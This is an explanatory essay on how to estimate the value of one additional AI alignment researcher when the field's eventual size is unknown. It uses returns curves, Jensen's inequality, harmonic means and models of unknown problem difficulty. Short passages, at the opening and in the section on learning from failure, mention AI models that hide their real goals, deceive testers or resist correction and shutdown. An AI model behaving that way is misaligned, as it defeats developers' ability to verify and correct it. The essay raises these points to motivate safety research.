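# The value of one more alignment researcher when the future size of the field is unknown

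## What a marginal alignment researcher is, and why the field's later size matters

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, especially systems more capable than people. This is difficult because training selects a model for good behaviour on the training data, and the internal goals that produce this behaviour may not be the ones the developers intended. The difference can stay hidden until the model is in a situation unlike anything in training. Some researchers work on interpretability, which tries to identify a model's goals and knowledge from its internal workings. Others try to build systems that will not resist correction or shutdown, a property called corrigibility, or test existing models for deception.

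Alignment research has a deadline, but nobody knows when it is. A system that can outwit people and pursues the wrong goal could do irreversible damage, so developers have to be using alignment methods before such a system is running. In this report, "solved in time" means that they are. A method that only partly works may still lower the risk, but treating success as a yes-or-no matter lets us ask how much one more researcher would raise its probability.

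### Total effort and the returns curve

The unit of effort is the researcher-year, a year of full-time work by one researcher of typical ability. Total effort, N, is the number of researcher-years, past and future, that go into the problem before the world needs a solution. The returns curve, f(N), is the probability of solving the problem in time, as a function of total effort. The marginal value, f'(N), is the slope of that curve, which is the rise in probability from one more researcher-year when total effort is N.

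Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 researcher-years would give a 10% chance of success and that each doubling beyond that adds five percentage points (logarithmic returns). The last column below is the chance of success divided by total effort.

| Total effort N (researcher-years) | Chance of success f(N) | Marginal value f'(N), percentage points | Average f(N)/N, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
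| 1,000 | 10% | 0.0072 | 0.0100 |
| 2,000 | 15% | 0.0036 | 0.0075 |
| 4,000 | 20% | 0.0018 | 0.0050 |
| 8,000 | 25% | 0.0009 | 0.0031 |
| 16,000 | 30% | 0.00045 | 0.0019 |

If total effort comes to 1,000 researcher-years, one more year of work has about a 1 in 14,000 chance of turning failure into success. At 16,000 researcher-years, that chance is about 1 in 220,000. Over that range the chance of success triples, while the value of an extra year falls by a factor of sixteen. Returns are diminishing, meaning that each extra year adds less than the one before. The average value of a year falls more slowly, so the ratio of average to marginal value rises as the field grows.

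### Average, marginal and counterfactual contributions

It is easy to confuse the average with the marginal, and one of the few public attempts to put a number on an alignment career did so. Hazem (2026), a first-year university student deciding what to do after graduation, reports in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* finding only one earlier calculation of the kind, Jordan Taylor's *Expected impact of a career in AI safety under different opinions*. Taylor, a PhD student working on quantum simulation algorithms, posted it as a table in 2022 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good with limited time and money. Taylor wanted to know how far opinions about AI would have to shift before a move into AI safety stopped looking worthwhile, and found that the work would seem unimportant only to someone with an unusual combination of confident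 beliefs, namely that the field is well staffed, its research is useless and humanity is almost certain to die out soon anyway.

In one step of the calculation, Taylor gave the research community a 10% chance of averting disaster in scenarios where AI would be misaligned by default, then divided that chance by the number of people expected in the field. With 1,000 people, each person's share is 0.01 percentage points.

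A commenter beneath the table objected that this is the average contribution, whereas someone deciding whether to join needs the marginal one. The commenter argued that the chance of averting disaster with 500 people is surely a lot more than half the chance with 1,000. If 500 people would have an 8% chance and 1,000 people a 10% chance, for example, the first 500 add an average of 0.016 percentage points each and the next 500 only 0.004. A newcomer to a field of 1,000 would add less than 0.004 points, though dividing by headcount credits that person with 0.01.

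The commenter also proposed spreading the 10% over doublings of the field's cumulative effort, adjusted for quality, instead of evenly over people. Over some range, each doubling would cut the remaining risk by a fixed percentage, which the commenter suggested might be 5–10%. These reductions are relative, so a 5% cut would lower a 20% risk to 19%. Ten doublings, about a thousandfold increase in effort, would lower that 20% to about 12% if each cut the risk by 5%, or to about 7% if each cut it by 10%.

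The commenter thought that Taylor's estimate could end up only a bit smaller after this correction, because if disaster is likely with no effort at all, there is a lot of probability to divide among the levels of effort above zero. The arithmetic roughly supports this. If 90% of the risk remains, a newcomer is worth about two-thirds of Taylor's average with a 5% cut per doubling, and about a third more than that average with a 10% cut. The choice between 5% and 10% therefore matters about as much as the conceptual mistake did, and the commenter offered no evidence for either figure.

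Taylor accepted the point and added a correction factor to the spreadsheet. The factor assumes that contributions decline exponentially, with each researcher contributing a constant fraction less than the one before. The newcomer's share is the area under this curve between the last current researcher and the next one. The user sets the rate of decline by estimating how much of its chance the community would keep if it were half its size. If the estimate is 80%, as in the example above, a newcomer to a field of 1,000 adds about 0.0018 points, less than a fifth of the average.

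The same 80% also fits a curve on which every doubling of the field adds two points, and there the newcomer adds about 0.0029 points. Doubling the field again, to 2,000 people, would add two points on this curve but only 0.6 on Taylor's, because exponential decay brings Taylor's curve close to a ceiling. Asking people what would happen if the field halved therefore doesn't show how much value further growth would add.

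Another reader thought the whole objection was nitpicky. This reader said that something like logarithmic productivity might hold on average, but that nobody could write down a curve for what talent produces, because too much depends on details that only the research can reveal. The true curve might have odd bends or stretches of increasing returns. For example, one researcher might be a hundred times better than everyone else and still fail alone, while an organisation built around that person succeeded. Or someone might think that no current work helps at all, in which case doubling it seven times would achieve little, but a hundred times the talent might succeed if organised in a particular way.

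I think the reply is right about precision and wrong about what follows.

Anyone who puts a number on a career assumes some curve relating the field's size to its total value, knowingly or not. Dividing total value by headcount assumes a straight line from zero, which is less plausible than most of the alternatives. The average can overstate or understate what a newcomer adds, and where returns are increasing, a newcomer may add more than the average.

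The marginal value f'(N) depends on the field's final total, regardless of when a person joins. Removing one researcher-year from a total of 16,000 causes the same loss whether the work was done in 2022 or in the last year before the deadline, because later researchers would have picked up the most obvious early tasks. The same reader also argued that Taylor's figure is too low for someone who joined in 2022, when the field had far fewer than 500 people, because early researchers are more valuable. Early work is worth more only if later researchers could not have done it instead, or if the total stays small.

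Then there is the counterfactual contribution: the difference between the world in which a particular person takes a post and the world in which that person does not. Three cases show how far it can depart from f'(N):

- If the post would otherwise stay empty, the person adds the full marginal value of the work.
- If an equally good candidate would have filled it, and now leaves the field, the person adds nothing.
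- If that other candidate finds different alignment work instead, total effort still rises by one person's work, and the contribution is back to the full marginal value.

Hazem treats the contribution as zero whenever someone equally good would have taken the role, which overlooks the last case. Hazem then keeps 30% of the marginal value, which the paper describes as a judgment call, and supports this with growth figures from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Applications there rise 1.8-fold a year, while the number of working researchers rises only 1.25-fold. Hazem reads this as a sign that replacements are not always available, but it could equally mean that each post has more and more applicants able to fill it. Deciding between these readings would require knowing how good the rejected applicants are. Taylor worried less about replacement in alignment than in most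 fields, because alignment had so much room to grow.

With Hazem's other inputs, a new graduate with 3.6 working years before human-level AI arrives counts for about 1.7 researcher-years, because beginners produce less than the average researcher. The field's total is roughly 15,000. At a 5% risk reduction per doubling, those 1.7 years cut the risk by about eight parts in a million, or about two and a half after the 30% adjustment. Hazem later warned that some numbers in the piece were wrong, including the probability of catastrophe, which this part of the calculation doesn't use. It does use the 5%, which began as a guess in the comments under Taylor's table. Four years later that guess was the default setting of a calculator, although Hazem could find no empirical measurement of it.

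### Neglectedness as a rule of thumb

Most people choosing a career use a shortcut instead of drawing a returns curve. The *80000 Hours Starter Guide* (2022) advises readers to compare problems by scale, tractability and neglectedness, and to look for the biggest gaps in existing efforts. The EA Forum's *Neglectedness* entry defines neglectedness as the amount of resources currently going to a problem. Where returns diminish, a problem with fewer resources should still have good opportunities open.

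Paul Christiano, later a prominent alignment researcher, gave the idea a more exact form in 80,000 Hours' *Neglectedness and impact* (2014). If society funds every kind of project until the last dollar spent on each produces equal value by society's standards, someone who cares about one outcome ten times as much as society does will get about ten times as much value, by their own standards, from a dollar spent there. This result covers projects that society very nearly funds, but projects it has never seriously considered may be arbitrarily bad. Christiano also defends using a rough rule, because people often invest in resources they will only use later, and predicting what opportunities will exist then may be harder than relying on the rule. Training for a research career is one such investment.

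Critics have found several ways the shortcut can fail. The forum writer sbehmer argued in *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact?* (2018) that diminishing returns do not guarantee a higher marginal value for the more neglected problem. Suppose one problem has 16,000 researcher-years behind it, and doubling that effort would add five percentage points to the chance of solving it. Another has 1,000 researcher-years behind it, and doubling that effort would add a hundredth of a point. An extra year on the more crowded problem would still add about thirty times as much. *Against neglectedness* adds that the rule ignores how steeply returns fall, and that it does not apply where work does little good until someone combines it all at the end, as may be the case for alignment. Saulius Šimčikas has argued that a cause can even be too neglected, because the first people to work on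 it have to do the work of setting it up.

The word "currently" makes the definition hard to apply to alignment. Today's headcount is roughly known. Hazem cites a count of about 1,100 technical and non-technical people in September 2025. But f'(N) depends on all the work that people will have done by the time the world needs a solution, and most of that work may lie in the future. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written on AI risk, remarked on the Forum during Joe Biden's presidency that AI safety had always had far more media coverage than people doing something about it, and that this might continue. He wanted to see whether the attention would put more than a few hundred people to work on the problem itself. Hazem's calculator uses a total of 15,000 researcher-years. If the total turns out to be 5,000, the same career is worth three times as much, and if it turns out to be 150,000,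 a tenth as much.

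## Why the whole range of possible field sizes matters, and not the average

Hazem's calculator takes a single figure for the field's total effort. If returns are logarithmic and the total is uncertain, averaging the possible totals and reading the marginal value off the returns curve at that average gives too low an answer. An extra year of work is worth much more in a small field, so futures with a small field contribute to its expected value far out of proportion to their probability.

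### The argument in steps

The argument has four premises:

1. In a future where total effort comes to N, one more researcher-year raises the chance of solving the problem in time by f'(N).
2. Nobody knows N today, but people can give rough probabilities to its possible values.
3. The overall chance of success is the average of f(N) over those values, weighted by their probabilities.
4. Marginal value is a convex function of N, which means that its graph sags: it drops steeply at first and then levels off.

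The first three premises give the value of one more researcher-year:

E[f'(N)] = p₁f'(N₁) + p₂f'(N₂) + …

E stands for expected value, the probability-weighted average over all the possibilities, and p₁ is the probability that total effort is N₁. This step doesn't depend on anyone's attitude to risk. Since f(N) is already a probability, E[f'(N)] is how much the overall chance of success rises when every possible total grows by one year.

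The fourth premise makes E[f'(N)] larger than f'(E[N]), the marginal value at the average total.

The first premise relies on two simplifications, that the newcomer's work doesn't change how much work other people do and that the same returns curve applies in every future. If the problem tends to be easier or harder in futures where the field is small, each future needs its own curve, which changes the numbers but not the method of averaging.

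As an invented example, suppose total effort will be 1,000 researcher-years with probability 10%, 10,000 with probability 60% and 100,000 with probability 30%. Under logarithmic returns, the marginal value f'(N) is proportional to 1/N, so the expected marginal value is proportional to the average of 1/N.

| Total effort N | Probability | 1/N | Probability × 1/N | Share of expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
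| 1,000 | 10% | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 61% |
| 10,000 | 60% | 0.0001 | 0.00006 | 37% |
| 100,000 | 30% | 0.00001 | 0.000003 | 2% |
| Sum | 100% | | 0.000163 | 100% |

The average total is 36,100 researcher-years, and 1/36,100 is 0.0000277. The expected marginal value is therefore about 5.9 times the marginal value at the average. If each doubling of effort adds five percentage points to the chance of success, as in the earlier table, one extra researcher-year has about a 1 in 85,000 chance of turning failure into success. Using only the average total would give a chance of 1 in 500,000.

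The small-field scenario has only a 10% probability but supplies 61% of the value of an extra researcher-year, so the estimate depends heavily on that probability. If it falls to 5%, with the other 5% going to the middle scenario, the average field size rises by only about 1%, but the value of an extra researcher-year drops by 28%. The size of the large field matters much less. If it were a million researcher-years instead of 100,000, the average would rise more than eightfold, but the value of an extra researcher-year would fall by less than 2%. Someone trying to improve the estimate should therefore focus on how likely a small field is, and needs only a rough figure for the size of a large one.

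The second change also shows that more uncertainty doesn't always mean more value. A million-year field widens the range only toward larger fields, so the value goes down slightly. Uncertainty raises the value only compared with a field certain to have the same average size.

In this example, there is a 90% chance that the total is 10,000 or more, in which case the extra year is worth less than its expected value. An estimate can be right on average and still too high nine times out of ten if the tenth case is worth ten or a hundred times as much as the others. The same reasoning applies to choosing a research topic. A commenter on *Which questions can't we punt*, a Forum post about which AI strategy questions can wait, calculated that a 50% chance of more than a hundred times as much later work only halves the value of working on a topic now.

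The mathematical result behind this is Jensen's inequality. Savage's *The Flaw of Averages Trifecta* explains that averaging the results of a nonlinear function gives a different answer from applying the function to the average input. For a convex function, the value at the average input is never more than the average of the values, and the two are equal only if all the inputs are the same or the function is linear (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *Jensen inequality*).

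A straight line joining two points on a sagging curve lies above the curve between them. The middle of the line gives the average of the two values, and the curve directly below it gives the value at the average input. If the value is 1/N, where N is the total number of researchers, and totals of 1,000 and 100,000 are equally likely, the average value is about 25 times the value at the average total.

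### Diminishing returns are not enough

Diminishing returns alone don't imply that uncertainty makes an extra researcher more valuable. They mean only that the marginal value, f', falls as N grows, while Jensen's inequality depends on how it falls. For uncertainty to raise the value, the fall has to slow down, so that going from 1,000 researcher-years to 2,000 reduces the marginal value more than going from 2,000 to 3,000. In terms of derivatives, diminishing returns require f'' to be negative, but convex marginal value requires f''' to be positive, which a negative f'' doesn't guarantee.

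If marginal value falls in a straight line, from c when nobody has done any work to zero at 200,000 researcher-years, uncertainty about the size of the field makes no difference. In the three scenarios the marginal value is 99.5%, 95% and 50% of c, which averages 82%. It is also 82% of c at the average total of 36,100 researcher-years. Anyone who believed in this curve could safely use the average, even though returns diminish all the way along it.

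Uncertainty can even lower the value of one more researcher. This happens if marginal value falls slowly at first and then faster as the total N grows, as in c(1 − (N/200,000)²). With this formula, marginal value is about 97% of c at the average total, but its average over the three scenarios is only 92% of c.

Economists have drawn the same distinction in the theory of saving. People who dislike financial risk get less from each extra pound the richer they are, but this diminishing return alone does not make them save more when their future income becomes uncertain. Their marginal utility (the benefit of an extra pound) must also be convex, a condition that Kimball (1989), in *Precautionary Saving in the Small and in the Large*, credits to Hayne Leland and Agnar Sandmo. If utility is quadratic, marginal utility is a straight line, so adding a risk that is zero on average does not change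 expected marginal utility and gives the person no reason to save more. Kimball called the tendency to prepare for uncertainty "prudence", to distinguish it from risk aversion, the dislike of uncertainty. In the alignment case, other people's future work corresponds to the uncertain income, and one's own researcher-year corresponds to the savings.

Logarithmic returns meet both conditions. Because f bends downwards, uncertainty about N lowers the chance of success. If each doubling adds five percentage points, that chance is about 30% over the three scenarios, compared with 36% if the total were certain to be 36,100. Because f' is convex, the same uncertainty raises the value of one more year. People often mistakenly assume that diminishing returns are enough to produce this second effect, perhaps because they are enough to produce the first.

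### The harmonic mean

Many calculations allow only one figure for the size of the field. Under logarithmic returns, the harmonic mean of the possible totals gives exactly the right answer. It is calculated by averaging the reciprocals of the totals and taking the reciprocal of the result. In the example it is 1/0.000163, or about 6,100 researcher-years, so an extra year is worth as much as it would be in a field certain to reach that size.

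The other common summaries all give too low a value:

| Figure used for N | Researcher-years | Share of the true value it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 36,100 | 17% |
| Geometric mean | 15,800 | 39% |
| Median | 10,000 | 61% |
| Harmonic mean | 6,100 | 100% |

The median does better than the mean because a very large field at the top of the range doesn't pull it up. But it doesn't reflect how small the small fields are, which matters most. If the smallest total in the example were 500 instead of 1,000, the median would stay at 10,000 and the value of an extra year would rise by about 60%.

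Kimball defines an "equivalent precautionary premium" as the certain loss that would affect a person's decision as much as the risk does. Here the premium is the difference between the mean and the harmonic mean field size, about 30,000 researcher-years. Uncertainty about the size of the field therefore raises the value of one more year as much as a certain loss of about 30,000 researcher-years from a field of 36,100 would.

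Someone who has a range of totals in mind and uses a calculator like Hazem's should therefore enter something close to the harmonic mean of that range. An entry of 15,000 could be sensible as a harmonic mean, but it would be much too high as the arithmetic mean of a wide range.

### A smooth range of field sizes

Three scenarios are a crude description of anyone's beliefs. When a quantity might plausibly lie anywhere across several orders of magnitude, people often describe it with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. Call the mean of ln N m and its standard deviation s. The median total is then exp(m), and s measures how wide the range is. *1/E(X) is not E(1/X)*, a Forum post about cost-effectiveness estimates, works out the ratio between the two ways of averaging, and it takes three steps:

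- The mean of a lognormal quantity is E[N] = exp(m + s²/2). Its reciprocal is 1/E[N] = exp(−m − s²/2).
- The logarithm of 1/N is −ln N, so 1/N is also lognormal, with −m in place of m and the same s. This gives E[1/N] = exp(−m + s²/2).
- Dividing the second result by the first leaves exp(s²).

The true value of an extra year is thus exp(s²) times the value at the mean. This ratio doesn't depend on the median, so the correction is the same for a field of about a thousand researcher-years as for one of about a million, if people are equally unsure of both in proportional terms. Using the median instead of the mean gives a smaller error, since the true value is then exp(s²/2) times the estimate.

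The same method works if marginal value falls at a different rate. Let f'(N) be proportional to N⁻ᵃ, where a = 1 is the logarithmic case and higher values of a mean a steeper fall. Then E[N⁻ᵃ] = exp(−am + a²s²/2), while the value at the mean is exp(−am − as²/2). The ratio of the first to the second is exp(a(a + 1)s²/2), which becomes exp(s²) when a = 1.

| s | Central 90% of totals lie within this factor of the median | Ratio for a = 0.5 | Ratio for a = 1 | Ratio for a = 2 |
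|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 5.2 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 20 |
| 1.5 | 12 | 2.3 | 9.5 | 850 |
| 2 | 27 | 4.5 | 55 | 160,000 |

In the three-scenario example, s is about 1.4. A lognormal range with that spread would give a ratio of 6.7, close to the example's 5.9.

When s is 0.5, meaning that someone is fairly sure of the total to within a factor of about two, using the mean causes little error unless returns fall steeply, but by s = 1.5 it is a serious mistake. The correction grows this quickly because s is squared inside an exponential, which also makes the correction sensitive to small changes in s. Two people who agree about the median and about logarithmic returns, but who choose 1.5 and 2 for s, will apply corrections that differ by a factor of nearly six.

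Under logarithmic returns, weighting each future by 1/N moves the bell curve for ln N to the left by s standard deviations without changing its shape. Half of the expected value therefore comes from futures more than s standard deviations below the median. These are the smallest 16% of possible fields for s = 1, the smallest 7% for s = 1.5, and the smallest 2.3% for s = 2. In the last case, it is hard to see what evidence could show whether a lognormal curve is right about so thin a tail.

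### Which quantity to average

The idea of averaging 1/N has been around in writing on AI risk for over a decade. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, compared the value of safety work aimed at AI that arrives soon with work aimed at AI that arrives later. The comparison depends partly on r, the total resources that each problem will receive before it needs a solution. Cotton-Barratt first writes this term as a ratio of the two totals, then remarks that it would be better to think of it as a ratio of their reciprocals, because the calculation should use the expectations of 1/r.

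According to a footnote in the report's appendix, two options should be compared by the ratio of their expected values, not by the expected value of their ratio. Suppose a year of work on problem A is worth 1 in one future and 10 in another, while a year on problem B is worth 10 in the first and 1 in the second. If the two futures are equally likely, both options have an expected value of 5.5, so they are equally good. But the ratio of A's value to B's is 0.1 in the first future and 10 in the second, which averages 5.05. The ratio of B's value to A's also averages 5.05, so anyone who averaged the ratios would conclude that each problem was about five times as good as the other.

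Cost-effectiveness analysts know this mistake well. Stinnett and Paltiel (1997), in *Estimating CE ratios under second-order uncertainty*, showed that the theory behind cost-effectiveness analysis requires dividing average cost by average effect, instead of averaging the ratio of cost to effect. *Probability distributions of Cost-Effectiveness can be misleading*, another Forum post, gives an example where $10,000 is equally likely to save 1, 100 or 199 lives. The average is 100 lives, so many such projects together would save lives at $100 each. But the average of the three costs per life is about $3,400, nearly all of it from the case where the money saves one person.

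Averaging 1/N is correct here, although it resembles that mistake in giving a lot of weight to cases where the denominator is small. The average should be of whatever the decision-maker wants more of. A donor wants to save lives, and lives saved add up across projects, but dollars per life do not. Someone choosing alignment research wants a higher chance of success, and under logarithmic returns one more researcher raises that chance in proportion to 1/N.

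In a post on the value of research in general, Cotton-Barratt takes the same approach to a problem with no deadline. If the solution would otherwise arrive in year n, when funders are spending R(n) a year on the problem, an extra dollar today brings it forward by 1/R(n) years. That dollar is worth B(n)/R(n), where B(n) is the benefit of having the solution a year sooner. Cotton-Barratt multiplies this value by the probability that the solution comes in year n, then adds up the results for all years. Dividing the average benefit by the average spending would give the wrong answer.

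### Why the formula fails near zero

Marginal value cannot follow 1/N all the way down to N = 0, because 1/N grows without limit and a chance of success cannot. On the curve where each doubling adds five percentage points, 1,000 researcher-years give a 10% chance of success, 500 give 5% and 250 give 0%. Below 250, the logarithmic formula would produce negative probabilities.

Cotton-Barratt's model of problems of unknown difficulty includes these limits. Let x be the effort at which a solution first becomes plausible and y the effort by which it is certain. The model assumes the difficulty is equally likely to fall in any doubling between them. When the total effort N is between x and y, an extra unit adds 1/(wN) to the chance of success, where w is the natural logarithm of y/x. The invented curve fits the model with x at 250 researcher-years and y twenty doublings higher, at about 260 million.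 If the total is well below x, an extra year achieves nothing in the model, because the new total is still too small to solve the problem. Cotton-Barratt also cautions that, for whole fields of research, the logarithmic approximation can become inaccurate near the beginning or the end.

Ignoring the lower limit can change the answer a lot. Suppose the small field in the three-scenario example came to 200 researcher-years instead of 1,000. Without a threshold, 1/N would raise the expected value of an extra year from 0.000163 to 0.000563. With a threshold at 250, the small field contributes nothing and the expected value is 0.000063, about a ninth as much. This is still more than twice the value at the average total, so the average gives too low an answer here, but the size of the correction depends heavily on where the threshold is.

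The lognormal results need the same care, because a lognormal distribution always gives some probability to totals near zero. With a median of 16,000 researcher-years and s = 2, the formula gives a ratio of 55. But about 47% of that expected value comes from futures with fewer than 250 researcher-years, where the curve gives no chance of success. Leaving those futures out cuts the ratio to about 29. With s = 1, those futures supply less than a thousandth of the value, so leaving them out barely changes the ratio.

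For some distributions of the total N, the average of 1/N is infinite. This happens, for example, if someone treats every total between zero and 100,000 as equally likely. A computer simulation would still return a finite number, but that number would depend on how close to zero the smallest random draw was. One can avoid this by choosing a lowest plausible total and deciding separately what an extra year would achieve below it.

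More than a thousand people already work in the field, so the total number of researcher-years cannot end up near zero. But relevance-adjusted effort, which weights work by how much it bears on the problem that actually arises, could be very small. If the systems that matter are unlike those people study today, most of the work done so far may count for little. An extra year could then be unusually valuable or nearly useless, depending on which side of the threshold the adjusted total falls and whether the newcomer's work would be more relevant than everyone else's.

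## Why returns to research may be logarithmic

Most of the calculations so far assume logarithmic returns. The main argument for this assumption is that people who don't know how hard a problem is, even to within a factor of ten, should expect each doubling of effort to help about equally.

### One problem of unknown difficulty

Cotton-Barratt set out this argument in 2014. It applies to problems that need solving only once and are hard to compare with others, such as building an economical fusion reactor or writing down exactly what people value. Each problem has a difficulty, D, which is the total effort needed to solve it. There is no benefit from stopping short of D or from continuing past it.

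If everyone knew that D was 20,000 researcher-years, the returns curve would be a single step. An extra year would be worth as much as the whole solution if it brought the field's total up to 20,000, and worth nothing otherwise. For example, it would be worthless in a field that was going to reach 15,000 or 30,000 researcher-years without it.

When nobody knows D, f(N) is the probability that D is no greater than N. The marginal value f'(N) is the probability that D lies between N and N + 1, in which case one more year turns failure into success. The chance of success now rises smoothly with effort, at a rate that depends on how likely people think each level of difficulty is.

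In Cotton-Barratt's model, as before, D is equally likely to fall in any doubling between a lowest plausible value, Dmin, and a highest, Dmax. The logarithmic curve follows in four steps:

- On a logarithmic scale, the whole range has length ln(Dmax/Dmin).
- A total effort of N covers the part of the range from Dmin up to N, which has length ln(N/Dmin).
- The chance of success is the share of the range that this effort covers, so f(N) = ln(N/Dmin)/ln(Dmax/Dmin).
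- The slope of ln N is 1/N, so f'(N) = 1/(N ln(Dmax/Dmin)).

Suppose solving alignment could take anywhere from 100 to 10 million researcher-years. Then ln(Dmax/Dmin) is about 11.5, and each doubling of effort adds about six percentage points to the probability of success.

| Total effort N (researcher-years) | Chance of success | Chance that one more year makes the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% | 87 in a million |
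| 10,000 | 40% | 8.7 in a million |
| 100,000 | 60% | 0.87 in a million |
| 1,000,000 | 80% | 0.087 in a million |

These bounds are invented, but the marginal value isn't very sensitive to them. Raising Dmax from 10 million to a billion lowers the value of a year at N = 10,000 from about 9 in a million to about 6 in a million. By contrast, a tenfold increase in N divides the value by ten.

A fixed threshold may look artificial, since researchers can be lucky or unlucky. Cotton-Barratt expected that allowing for luck would make little difference, and a short calculation supports this. Suppose each researcher-year has the same small chance, λ, of producing the solution. If people knew λ, the marginal value would be λe^(−λN), which isn't logarithmic. But if λ could be anything from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 million, with every doubling equally likely, the marginal value averages out to:

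f'(N) = (e^(−N/Dmax) − e^(−N/Dmin)) / (N ln(Dmax/Dmin))

At N = 10,000 the top line is 0.999, so the answer is almost the same as before. The logarithmic shape comes from not knowing how hard the problem is, and it doesn't need a sharp threshold.

### How much ignorance the argument needs

The logarithmic scale is also an assumption. If the problem were equally likely to need any number of researcher-years between 100 and 10 million, returns would be linear, but there would be a 90% chance that it needs more than a million. Someone with no idea of the scale has no reason to be so confident that the problem is that hard.

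As a rough test for this kind of ignorance, Cotton-Barratt suggests that no tenfold range of difficulty should have more than a 30% chance of containing D. The example passes, since each tenfold range has a 20% chance. Real beliefs about D probably form a hump instead of a flat line. Cotton-Barratt accepts that the flat version is crude, but thinks it is seldom wrong by much more than a factor of two over the middle of the range.

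If the number of researcher-years needed instead follows a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, with 90% of its probability between 100 and 10 million, the marginal value of a researcher-year at N = 10,000 is about 11 in a million, compared with 9 in a million under logarithmic returns. The marginal value falls 6.5-fold from 1,000 to 10,000 researcher-years and about 15-fold from 100,000 to a million, whereas under logarithmic returns it would fall tenfold both times.

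The simple formula can be even less accurate when we know something about the structure of the problem. Cotton-Barratt gives two examples. If a solution needs 1,000 units of routine work and a breakthrough of unknown difficulty, the first 1,000 units can't solve the problem alone, and much of the probability of success may lie just above that point. Or there may be a slow but certain method that takes 100,000 units, in which case the probability has a spike there. Someone who thinks alignment can't be solved without long experiments on systems that don't exist yet has this kind of knowledge and shouldn't use the simple formula.

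The formula also assumes that a solution exists. If the probability of that is only p, every value in the table should be multiplied by p.

### Learning from failure

If people would recognise a solution, then failing to find one shows that D is larger than the effort so far. Suppose 5,000 researcher-years had gone into the problem in the example without success. The same total probability would then be spread over 5,000 to 10 million, a shorter range on a log scale. At a final total of 10,000, an extra year would add about 13 in a million to the chance of success instead of 9. Past failure therefore makes an extra year more valuable, even though it lowers the chance of success at that total from 40% to 9%.

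The condition that researchers can recognise success may not hold in alignment. A method that works and a method that only hides a model's real goals could look the same in every test available today. To the extent that nobody can tell them apart, the lack of an agreed solution is weaker evidence that the problem is hard.

Cotton-Barratt also considers a version with no upper limit on difficulty, which Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen had proposed for the problem of building general-purpose AI. After z units of failed effort, the next unit succeeds with probability α/z. A small α means that very high difficulties remain likely. Seen from today, the marginal value at a later total N is proportional to N^−(1+α), which falls slightly faster than in the logarithmic case. With α = 0.13, which matches the example after 5,000 years of failure, the exponent is −1.13. The right value of α is hard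 to know, and Cotton-Barratt thinks most people would find it easier to guess an upper limit.

Failure can also mean that researchers tried the wrong thing. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models someone who can spend resources to think up new approaches and divides a fixed amount of effort among the existing ones. Some approaches can never work, but the solver can't tell which. The others succeed faster if the problem is easy. If the solver knows how hard the problem is, it is best never to return to an abandoned approach. If the difficulty is unknown, it is best to alternate between new approaches and old ones, because further failures make it more likely that the problem is hard, and on a hard problem an early failure is weaker evidence against the approach.

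In Wu's model, the chance of success depends on how effort is divided among approaches as well as on total effort. Ten thousand researcher-years achieve nothing if spent on one flawed approach, but might succeed if spread across twenty. A single curve f(N) therefore assumes some typical way of dividing the work, and a newcomer who opens up a promising new approach could add more than f'(N).

### Why a best guess of the difficulty misleads

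Replacing the range of possible difficulties with a best guess can greatly overstate the value of extra research. Suppose the rest of the world will put 10,000 researcher-years into a problem and a group of people could add 200. If the best guess is that the problem needs 10,100, treating that guess as certain implies that the group will turn failure into success. But if the difficulty could be anything from 100 to 10 million researcher-years, with each factor of ten equally likely, the group raises the chance of success by 0.17 percentage points. Even if the group knew the difficulty to within a single factor of ten, their work would add less than one percentage point.

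The mistake can also go the other way. If the best guess were 50,000, the same 200 years would look useless, although they would still add 0.17 points. Few people would defend either conclusion, but the claim that a field is not on track and that one big push would get it there often relies on the same reasoning. The push may still be worth making because it slightly raises the chance of solving a very important problem, but the people making it should expect that their work probably won't determine whether the problem is solved.

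A wider range for the difficulty D lowers the value of an extra year at any total well inside the range, because the same probability is spread over more possible difficulties. But a wider range for the field's size N around the same average raises the expected value of an extra year, as in the three-scenario example. Someone unsure about both can use the range for D to draw the returns curve, then average its slope over the range for N.

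### How far tractability can vary

If difficulty enters the formula only through a logarithm, problems shouldn't differ enormously in how much they benefit from extra effort. A Forum post, *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (2022), turns this into a rule of thumb. It defines tractability as the expected share of a problem that doubling the resources would solve, and takes 10% as a baseline.

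A problem ten times less tractable than the baseline would need ten doublings, about a thousand times the resources, to reach that 10%. The post argues that most solvable problems are easier than this, and that a thousand times the resources would, for example, give humanity a much better than 10% chance of starting a Mars colony. One doubling would almost fully solve a problem ten times more tractable than the baseline, and such opportunities are rare. Most problems worth considering should therefore have a tractability between 1% and 100% per doubling.

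In Cotton-Barratt's model, doubling the total resources devoted to a problem adds 30 percentage points to the chance of solving it if the difficulty could lie anywhere within a range of one factor of ten. It adds six points if the range covers five factors of ten, and three if it covers ten. For a doubling to add only one point, the range would have to cover about thirty factors of ten, so very low tractability must have some other cause.

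Cotton-Barratt argues that even large errors about a problem's difficulty matter little, unless the problem is impossible or so far from solution that current effort isn't yet in the range where success is plausible. In a rough estimate for fusion research, he assumes annual spending of $5 billion, a benefit of $1,000 billion a year and a 50% chance of success within a hundred times current resources. Each extra dollar then brings about $22 of benefit. If reaching that 50% chance took ten thousand times current resources instead, the figure would fall only to about $11.

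A commenter asked whether the hundredfold argument assumes its own conclusion. The author replied that it assumes something that implies the conclusion, namely that a problem's tractability doesn't change much with the resources already going to it. That is fair, so the argument is only as good as the assumption of logarithmic returns. Another commenter called logarithmic returns an "ignorance prior", which people should drop when they know more. For example, nobody had spent anything on a COVID-19 vaccine when the disease appeared, but going from $1 million to $2 million obviously wouldn't have gotten one to billions of people, whereas going from $100 billion to $200 billion might have.

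Two others discussed a school student who has spent 100 hours on a maths problem without success. One thought another 100 hours must have more than a 1% chance of solving it, since the student might find a trick. The other thought the chance could easily be lower if the student had tried every method they knew and couldn't learn new ones, but wasn't sure such a student was the right comparison for a research field, where people can learn new things.

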